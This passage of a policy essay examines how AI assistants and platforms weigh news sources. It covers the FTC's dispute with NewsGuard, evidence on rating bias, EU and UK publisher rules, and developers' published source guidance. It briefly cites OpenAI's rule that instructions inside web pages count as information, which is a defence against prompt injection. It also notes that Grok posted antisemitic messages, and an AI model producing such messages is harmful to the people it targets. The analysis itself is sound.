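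This is a good reason to forbid competitors from agreeing on a list, but a weaker reason to forbid one agency from using a list by default. WPP's order forbids both, in separate clauses. The FTC could reply that agencies can coordinate without speaking to one another if they all follow the same rater. Ferguson notes his earlier warning that third parties may not help competitors organize a boycott. No court has tested this theory at trial, because all the agencies settled. Public Knowledge's *The FTC's Consent Order in the Omnicom Ad Agency Merger* criticizes the Omnicom order for relying on partisan sources and social media discussion instead of economic studies.

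The two sides also disagree about why the FTC investigated NewsGuard. To prove retaliation, NewsGuard must show that the FTC would not have acted without a wish to punish NewsGuard's speech. It points to Ferguson's public remarks, including his claim that NewsGuard "seems to give a free pass" to major left-leaning outlets. The FTC says NewsGuard has mischaracterized his remarks, according to *FTC Blasts NewsGuard's Bid To Block Investigation* (Foretek, 2026).

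Ferguson argues that NewsGuard would have received the demand whatever it had published, because the demand was one of 17 still outstanding in a wide investigation and some went to organizations that don't do what NewsGuard does. This argument is weaker if the FTC objected to the views of several recipients. One of them was Media Matters, a left-leaning group that reported on advertisements appearing beside extremist posts on X. A judge blocked the demand to Media Matters in August 2025 as probable retaliation, and the D.C. Circuit, in *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025), declined to suspend that decision during the FTC's appeal. In his order, Ferguson argues that the two cases differ because Media Matters could identify a particular article that it believed had provoked the FTC, while NewsGuard could not.

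### Are the ratings politically biased?

The Media Research Center, a conservative group, reported in 2021 that left-leaning outlets scored 27 points higher with NewsGuard, on average, than right-leaning ones. It took the outlets' political leanings from AllSides. A gap that large needs an explanation, but it could have more than one:

published gap = difference in the outlets' conduct + rater's bias

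The 27 points could be entirely bias, entirely a difference in conduct, or some of each. They could even hide a bias in favour of the right, if the difference in conduct were larger than 27 points. Equal averages would be just as hard to interpret, as two invented cases show:

| Rater | Scores deserved (left, right) | Scores published (left, right) | Published gap | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats both sides alike | 80, 70 | 80, 70 | 10 | None |
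| Takes 10 points off every right-leaning outlet | 70, 80 | 70, 70 | 0 | 10 |

Comparing averages would make the first rater look biased and the second look fair. A rule that forced the averages to match would make the first rater's scores less accurate and leave the second rater's bias in place.

NewsGuard responds to the charge of bias against conservative outlets by pointing out that it scores Fox News above MSNBC, the *Washington Examiner* above the *Daily Beast*, and the *Daily Caller* above *Daily Kos*. These scores are good evidence against the claim that it overlooks the faults of every major left-leaning outlet. They don't rule out a smaller bias, because NewsGuard picked the pairs, and a conservative outlet that deserved 90 would still outscore a liberal one at 75 if bias lowered its score by ten points. NewsGuard also notes that one advocacy group accused it of bias against conservatives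 within months of another accusing it of bias towards them. Complaints from both sides are weak evidence of fairness, since outlets with low scores have a reason to complain whichever way a rater leans.

Estimating the difference in conduct requires evidence from someone other than the rater. *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh, Yang and colleagues, 2024) covers 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 US election. Conservative users shared far more links to low-quality news sites than liberal users did, even when only Republicans rated the sites' quality, so liberal raters can't be responsible for that result.

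The study suggests that some of the gap in expert ratings is real, but it can't show how much. It measured what people shared, so a few popular sites could account for much of the difference. Ordinary people also tend to distrust sites they don't know, which could lower the ratings of small conservative sites for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Agreement between rating bodies doesn't show how much of the gap is real either, because they could share a bias.

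A more direct test would check a random sample of each outlet's claims, with the outlet's name and political language removed, and then estimate

score = *a* + *b* × share of claims that are false + *c* × right-leaning

"Right-leaning" is 1 for a right-leaning outlet and 0 for a left-leaning one. If *c* were −8, right-leaning outlets would score eight points lower than left-leaning ones with the same error rate. Researchers would also have to account for ownership disclosure and NewsGuard's other criteria, or *c* would include real differences between outlets on those criteria. No published study appears to have done this analysis for NewsGuard. Researchers should also look separately at sites near NewsGuard's pass mark, where a small bias could change many verdicts but barely affect average scores.

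Process criteria leave less room for political judgement than a criterion such as "seriously misleading". An outsider can check whether a site published a correction last year, whatever the site's politics. But someone still has to decide what meets the criteria, and *Reason*'s low rating shows that an outlet can feel as wronged by a judgement about its policies as by one about its articles.

### If assistants relied on one rater

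NewsGuard also sells its ratings to AI developers, as R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win* notes. If the leading assistants all used those ratings to choose sources, they would resemble the six agencies in the earlier calculation. All of them would stop using an outlet with a mistakenly low score, and switching assistants wouldn't help its readers find it. Developers could also be accused of collusion, particularly if they chose the rater together.

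A government that wanted to change what assistants cite would then need to influence only one company, and it wouldn't have to win in court. The demand for records cost NewsGuard a large share of the revenue in question, and the agencies' orders restricted its sales without naming it as a defendant. Customers can also apply pressure by leaving or threatening to leave. A rater that depends on a few AI companies for most of its income would find it hard to criticize a publisher those companies needed as a partner.

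Pressuring any one rater achieves less when an assistant uses several. Suppose five raters give an outlet 30, 70, 75, 80 and 85, and an assistant uses the median, 75. If the outlet persuaded the harshest rater to change its 30 to 100, the median would rise only to 80, whereas the score would rise by 70 points if the assistant relied on that rater alone. The protection is weaker if the raters share evidence or if a government pressures them all, which the FTC's 17 demands show is possible.

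A developer could also let users choose a rater, much as WPP's order lets advertisers ask for a particular list. A user who distrusts NewsGuard could then pick another rater or none. This would partly address the complaint about imposed standards, but most people keep the default settings, so people would still have reason to dispute the choice of default.

### Weights that nobody can see

Developers might try to avoid these fights by keeping their source weights secret. Newsmax could campaign against its score because it knew the score. If the weights were secret, outlets would have less to lobby about, and manipulators would have less information about what to imitate.

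Secrecy also removes a useful check on the rater. NewsGuard says that more than 2,000 websites have improved their practices after dealing with its analysts, who ask for comment before failing a site. The company has an interest in reporting a high number, but publishers can't fix a problem, or show that the rater made a mistake, unless they know what the problem is. Officials and large publishers could still press a developer in private, and the public would be less likely to find out.

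Suppose an assistant stopped citing the newspaper in the lead case. The editor might notice a drop in readers, but she couldn't tell whether the assistant had lowered the paper's weight, found a better page or failed to get past the paywall. She could ask it the same questions many times and compare the sources it cited, but a change in its search system could produce the same results as a lower weight. To contest a lower weight, she would need to know that the developer had marked her paper down, which criterion it had applied and what evidence it had used.

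## What do laws and AI developers' own rules require?

Article 18 of the EU's European Media Freedom Act, which has applied since August 2025, requires large social media platforms to give publishers some of this information before removing their content. It is the closest legal model for accountability weighting because outlets that accept certain accountability mechanisms get better treatment than other users. But it governs content moderation, not how AI assistants rank sources.

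### What a publisher has to declare

To get this protection, an outlet has to declare to the platform that it:

- is a media provider and tells its readers its legal name, its owners and how much state advertising money it receives
- is editorially independent of EU governments, political parties, foreign countries and any body that a foreign country controls or finances
- answers to a regulator, or follows an industry code of editorial standards that its sector widely accepts
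- does not publish AI-generated content without human review or editorial control

It also has to give the platform contact details for itself and whoever oversees it. Correcting errors is not on the list, although the Act's preamble says industry codes can cover corrections and complaints.

The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the implementation of the declaration functionality* (February 2026) recommend a standard questionnaire with checkboxes. Outlets can upload evidence, but platforms shouldn't reject a declaration for lacking it. An outlet can declare either kind of oversight, so a broadcaster can name the regulator that supervises it and a newspaper can name its press council. The Commission acknowledges that press councils and similar bodies are less developed in some countries, which is the basis of Liberties' objection. A newspaper without a working press council could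 name a regulator instead, but that won't help if no regulator oversees newspapers or if the government controls the regulator.

A platform should accept or reject the declaration solely on these points, not on whether the outlet's content breaks the platform's rules. Article 18 therefore relies only on process criteria, so an outlet that often published false stories could keep its status as long as its declaration remained true.

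Freelancers can qualify if publishing is their professional activity. The pseudonymous engineer who writes about bridge failures probably couldn't, because he would have to tell readers his legal name.

### Notice and 24 hours to reply

Suppose the town in the lead case is in the EU, the local newspaper posts its story about the schools on Facebook, and Facebook decides that the post breaks its rules on health misinformation. If the newspaper has made a declaration, Facebook must send it the reasons and give it 24 hours to reply before removing the post or making it less visible. Facebook can still take either step afterwards. The anonymous website would get no such warning, because it can't truthfully declare that it tells readers who owns it.

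The exceptions are broad. A platform can allow less time in a crisis. It doesn't have to wait at all if the content is illegal, or if it is acting on its separate legal duties to protect children and reduce "systemic risks", which can include disinformation. A platform might not have to give notice if it treated the newspaper's story as a systemic risk rather than as a breach of its own rules. It could also put a warning label beside the story immediately, because labels don't count as a restriction.

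An outlet whose declaration is rejected can seek mediation or an out-of-court settlement. An outlet that is repeatedly restricted without good reason can require the platform to discuss the restrictions, then ask the European Board for Media Services, which represents national regulators, for an opinion. Platforms must also publish yearly figures on how many declarations they rejected and why. Outlets can't get comparable figures about changes to AI developers' source weights from those developers.

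### Checking the declarations

Under the guidelines, platforms should publish the declarations in a machine-readable format. An AI developer could use them to find which outlets claim to have outside oversight, and from whom. But a declaration shows only that somebody made the claim, so the developer would need to check it against the regulator's or press council's list of members. The Act's preamble also suggests that platforms rely on the Journalism Trust Initiative's machine-readable standard where relevant.

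To prevent automated abuse, such as a program registering a thousand lookalike sites, the outlet dates and signs its declaration and passes a CAPTCHA, a test that separates people from software. A person could still lie about a site, so the European Commission relies on outsiders to challenge false declarations. Regulators and press councils can tell the platform that a declaration is false. Fact-checkers and other civil society groups can also flag a problem, and the platform should then ask the regulator or press council to confirm it. Members of the public and academics can raise concerns through these groups.

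This procedure works best for claims about oversight. A press council knows who its members are, but it may not know that a foreign government secretly pays for a website. The guidelines suggest that platforms consult ownership databases, which will show a hidden backer only if someone has already found it.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 18 means. When the guidelines came out, six months after Article 18 took effect, the European Broadcasting Union complained that major platforms were still delaying compliance, according to Digital Watch's *EMFA guidance sets expectations for Big Tech media protections*.

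### Is ChatGPT covered?

Article 18 doesn't cover ChatGPT because it applies only to services designated as very large online *platforms*. On August 31, 2026, the Commission put ChatGPT in a separate category, that of very large search engines, which the EU's main law on online services, the Digital Services Act, treats differently from platforms. The Act's definition leaves search engines out, although *Article 18 ‘Media privilege’*, from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, describes the services covered as "platforms or search engines".

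Calling ChatGPT a platform would have brought it closer to Article 18. But platform law generally protects companies from liability for what their users upload, and Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that applying that law to a chatbot would have implied that the model's own words were someone else's content.

Some assistants operate inside designated platforms, as Grok does on X. Article 18 protects what a newspaper posts on X, but its text doesn't seem to cover Grok answering a question by citing a different source, because X has not removed or hidden the newspaper's post.

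The 24-hour rule would also be hard to apply to individual answers, because an assistant writes a new one for each question and can't warn every publisher it is about to leave out. A version for assistants could instead cover lasting decisions, such as removing a newspaper from an allowlist or lowering its weight. The editor in the lead case would then learn which criterion her paper had failed and could reply before the change took effect.

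#### What the search engine rules require

From January 2027, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) will require OpenAI to assess and reduce the systemic risks ChatGPT creates. If it doesn't comply, OpenAI could face fines of up to 6% of its global annual revenue. One of those risks is harm to media pluralism, the public's access to a variety of independent media. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the assessment should therefore cover how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers' visibility.

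If the Commission agrees, OpenAI may have to justify its choice of sources both when it cites lookalike sites, which could harm elections, and when it cites the same few accountable newspapers, which could harm pluralism. The law doesn't specify how to weigh these harms against each other or require any particular weight for accountability.

The rules' reach beyond search is less clear. Stan cites a Politico report that a request to name the candidates in a local election should be covered, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not be. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the designation doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and that the chat could count as a "related system" that OpenAI has to assess. ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million users in the EU, only part of ChatGPT's audience. Source weighting probably matters most in retrieval, so the rules should cover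 the main effects of a weighting policy either way.

The designation could also provide some of the missing evidence on how assistants choose sources, because approved researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is already using the same power to investigate whether Google's AI summaries harm media pluralism by taking clicks away from news sites.

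### Britain's tests for a news publisher

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 also gives special treatment to accountable publishers, but it defines them differently. The BBC, the Welsh-language broadcaster S4C and licensed broadcasters that publish news qualify as "recognised news publishers" without further tests. Any other publisher must meet all of these conditions:

- Its main purpose is to publish news-related material, which more than one person creates and which is subject to editorial control.
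- It publishes in the course of a business, whether or not for profit.
- It follows a standards code and has a procedure for handling complaints.
- It has a business address in the United Kingdom and is legally responsible for what it publishes there.
- It publishes its own name and address, and those of whoever controls it.

The Act excludes banned terrorist groups and organizations under British sanctions. A publisher can write its own standards code, so newspapers such as the *Guardian* and the *Financial Times* can qualify without joining the main press regulator. A lookalike site could also write its own code, but it would still have to name whoever controls the site.

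A one-person newsletter can't qualify under the British definition, however carefully its author handles complaints, because the material must come from more than one person. Freelancers can meet the European definition more easily. An AI developer that used the British definition as a test of accountability would exclude some specialists because they work alone.

The UK government's *Fact sheet on enhanced protections for journalism within the Online Safety Bill* explains that platforms would have to notify a recognised publisher and let it appeal before removing or moderating its content. *Online Safety Act 2023, Section 18* contains these duties, but the official text is marked "Prospective", meaning that they are not yet in force. Like the European rules, they concern moderation and give publishers no right to a higher ranking.

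### Britain's plan to promote trusted news

A newer British proposal does concern ranking. In June, the UK government's *Watch this space* (2026), a consultation paper on media policy, raised the possibility of requiring social media companies to make news from public service broadcasters prominent. The requirement could also benefit national and local newspapers. The UK government's *Plans for prominence of trusted news sources on social media* says these publishers could, for example, be more likely to appear at the top when people search for news. The consultation closed on August 31. The law firm CMS, in *Government consultation on a new direction for UK media*, reads the paper as not committing the government to legislate. The proposal covers social media and video-sharing platforms, not AI assistants.

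British television already gives prominence to broadcasters with strong accountability mechanisms. Public service broadcasters get the first five channels on a viewer's set and accept duties in return. They also answer to the regulator Ofcom, which requires accurate and impartial news, receives about 56,000 complaints about broadcasters a year and can impose penalties. These broadcasters therefore have a stronger accountability mechanism than most newspapers.

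But the same six broadcasters have held this status since 1997. A new outlet that accepted the same obligations couldn't get the same prominence today, though the government is considering whether other broadcasters and even YouTube channels could join the list. The government also points out that people who watch public service news are better informed and trust institutions more. But better-informed people may be more likely to choose those programs, so the correlation is weak evidence that promoting them in other people's feeds would make those people better informed or more trusting.

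Social media companies object that such rules could override users' choices and disadvantage other creators, according to The Star's *UK considers forcing social media firms to prioritise trusted news* (2026). A YouTube policy director for Europe argued that on YouTube "viewers decide what they want to watch", mxdwn reports. But YouTube influences that decision through its recommendations, and during the 2020 US election these heavily favoured channels the company considered authoritative.

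The concern about other creators is harder to dismiss. Moving a broadcaster to the top of search results moves others down. With an assistant's answer, those others may disappear altogether, because readers can't scroll down to the sources it left out.

Members of the US Congress, including Jim Jordan, raised a different objection, calling the plan an attack on free speech, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Congress warns British social media changes are an attack on free speech* (2026). A government that can promote news outlets has some power over those that report on it, even if it never asks for a favourable story. Enders Analysis' *Prominence for news online* (2026) identifies the more practical problem that "quality news" is extremely difficult to define and someone has to decide which providers qualify. A published list of accountability mechanisms would be easier to apply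 than "quality", but ministers could still choose the mechanisms that suited their preferred outlets.

### What AI developers tell their models

AI developers have published rules of their own, and these refer to the quality of sources without defining it very closely.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, ask models to describe the significant views on a disputed subject, "particularly those supported by reliable evidence". The Spec also tells models to treat instructions that appear inside a web page as information rather than as orders. This protects against one kind of manipulation, but not against false claims, such as a false number about lead in schools. The Spec doesn't use whether a source has an editor or a corrections policy as a test of whether its evidence is reliable.

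In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to show "appropriate skepticism toward content from low quality or unreliable websites", but leaves it to work out which websites are unreliable. Anthropic contrasts content from these sites with the output of a well-established programming tool. Anthropic also asks Claude to follow the evidence when it conflicts with the position of an official scientific or government body, which is a useful limit on deference to official status.

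Google has the most detailed standards, though it wrote them for the people who evaluate its search results, not as instructions to Gemini. These raters judge whether a page shows experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trust (E-E-A-T), and Google calls trust "the most important member of the E-E-A-T family". They also have to find out who is responsible for a website and look for independent information about its reputation, which is similar to a rating body's ownership checks. Google uses the ratings to test its search systems, and they don't directly determine where a particular page ranks, so the guidelines don't show how much weight an accountable owner gets in an AI summary.

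xAI has published many of the instructions it gives Grok. The prompt for Grok 4 in July 2025 told the model to look for sources representing all parties on questions about current events, and to "Assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". It made no exception for outlets with editors or press councils. The instruction covers viewpoints rather than facts, so it would apply to a newspaper's claim that the council neglected the schools but not to its report that two schools failed their tests. A model might not keep the two apart. And a search for "all parties" could give the anonymous website a place in the answer because it disagrees with the newspaper, even if it has no evidence.

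xAI's approach has the advantage that outsiders can see exact wording and notice when it changes. In the same month, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages, xAI deleted a line that encouraged politically incorrect claims, and the change was visible in the public files. None of the four companies publishes a list of weights for news sources. Even a complete prompt wouldn't show how the search system had ranked the pages before the model read them.

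### Does US law require neutrality?

President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. Models must be truthful, which includes acknowledging uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. They must also be ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless those judgements are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to put these principles into their contracts.

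The order doesn't forbid source weighting, and the first principle gives a developer a reason to use it, because a model can't identify when reliable information is contradictory without a way to identify which information is reliable. A weight based on whether a publisher corrects its errors is neutral on its face.

The risk is that an accountability weight could lead an assistant to cite fewer right-leaning outlets because fewer of them met the criteria, and an official could treat this as a partisan judgement. The FTC's orders against advertising agencies similarly treat adherence to journalistic standards as a kind of viewpoint. A model that had absorbed a political skew from its training text might comply because nobody put the skew there "intentionally", while a deliberate and better-tested weight would be open to challenge.

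The order directs officials to let companies meet the transparency requirement by publishing system prompts, specifications or evaluations, and to avoid making them reveal a model's internal parameters where practicable. A developer that published its accountability criteria and tested them for political bias would be in a much stronger position than one that kept its criteria secret.

The order applies only to federal purchases, so a company can sell a different version to the public. A law requiring private assistants to favour certain sources would face a constitutional obstacle. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reasoned that a platform's selection and arrangement of other people's posts can be protected expression. Courts have not settled how far that protection extends to answers an AI system writes.

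### Who decides?

These arrangements give the decisions to different people, as do the private alternatives:

| Arrangement | Who sets the standard | Who applies it | What a publisher can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 18 | EU lawmakers | Platforms, after checking with a regulator or press council if in doubt | Reply before removal, seek mediation |
| British publisher tests | Parliament | Platforms | Appeal before removal, once the duty is in force |
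| British prominence plan | Government and Parliament | Not yet decided | Not yet decided |
| Journalism Trust Initiative | An industry-backed standard | Accredited auditors | Fix the problem and apply again |
| A developer's own rules | The developer | Its search system and model | Complain to the developer |
| A user's choice of rater | The rater | The assistant | Persuade the rater, or the user |

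Article 18 divides the power more than the others do. Lawmakers wrote the conditions, and a minister can't remove one newspaper's protection without changing them for everyone. A press council can confirm that the newspaper is a member, but the platform decides what happens to the newspaper's posts and has to give reasons. This division protects publishers only where the regulator and press council are independent.

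An industry standard gives ministers less control than government rules would, but established publishers may write it to suit themselves. A developer can act faster than a government or an industry body, and can test how its source weights affect actual answers. But it also has a commercial interest in the outcome, because some of the publishers it ranks license content to it and others are suing it.

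Users already have a little of this power. The parent could tell her assistant to rely on the local newspaper, or to ignore sites that don't name their owners. But her instruction goes to the model, and the search system may have dropped the newspaper before any results reach the model. To give her a real choice, the developer would have to apply her preference to the search system as well.
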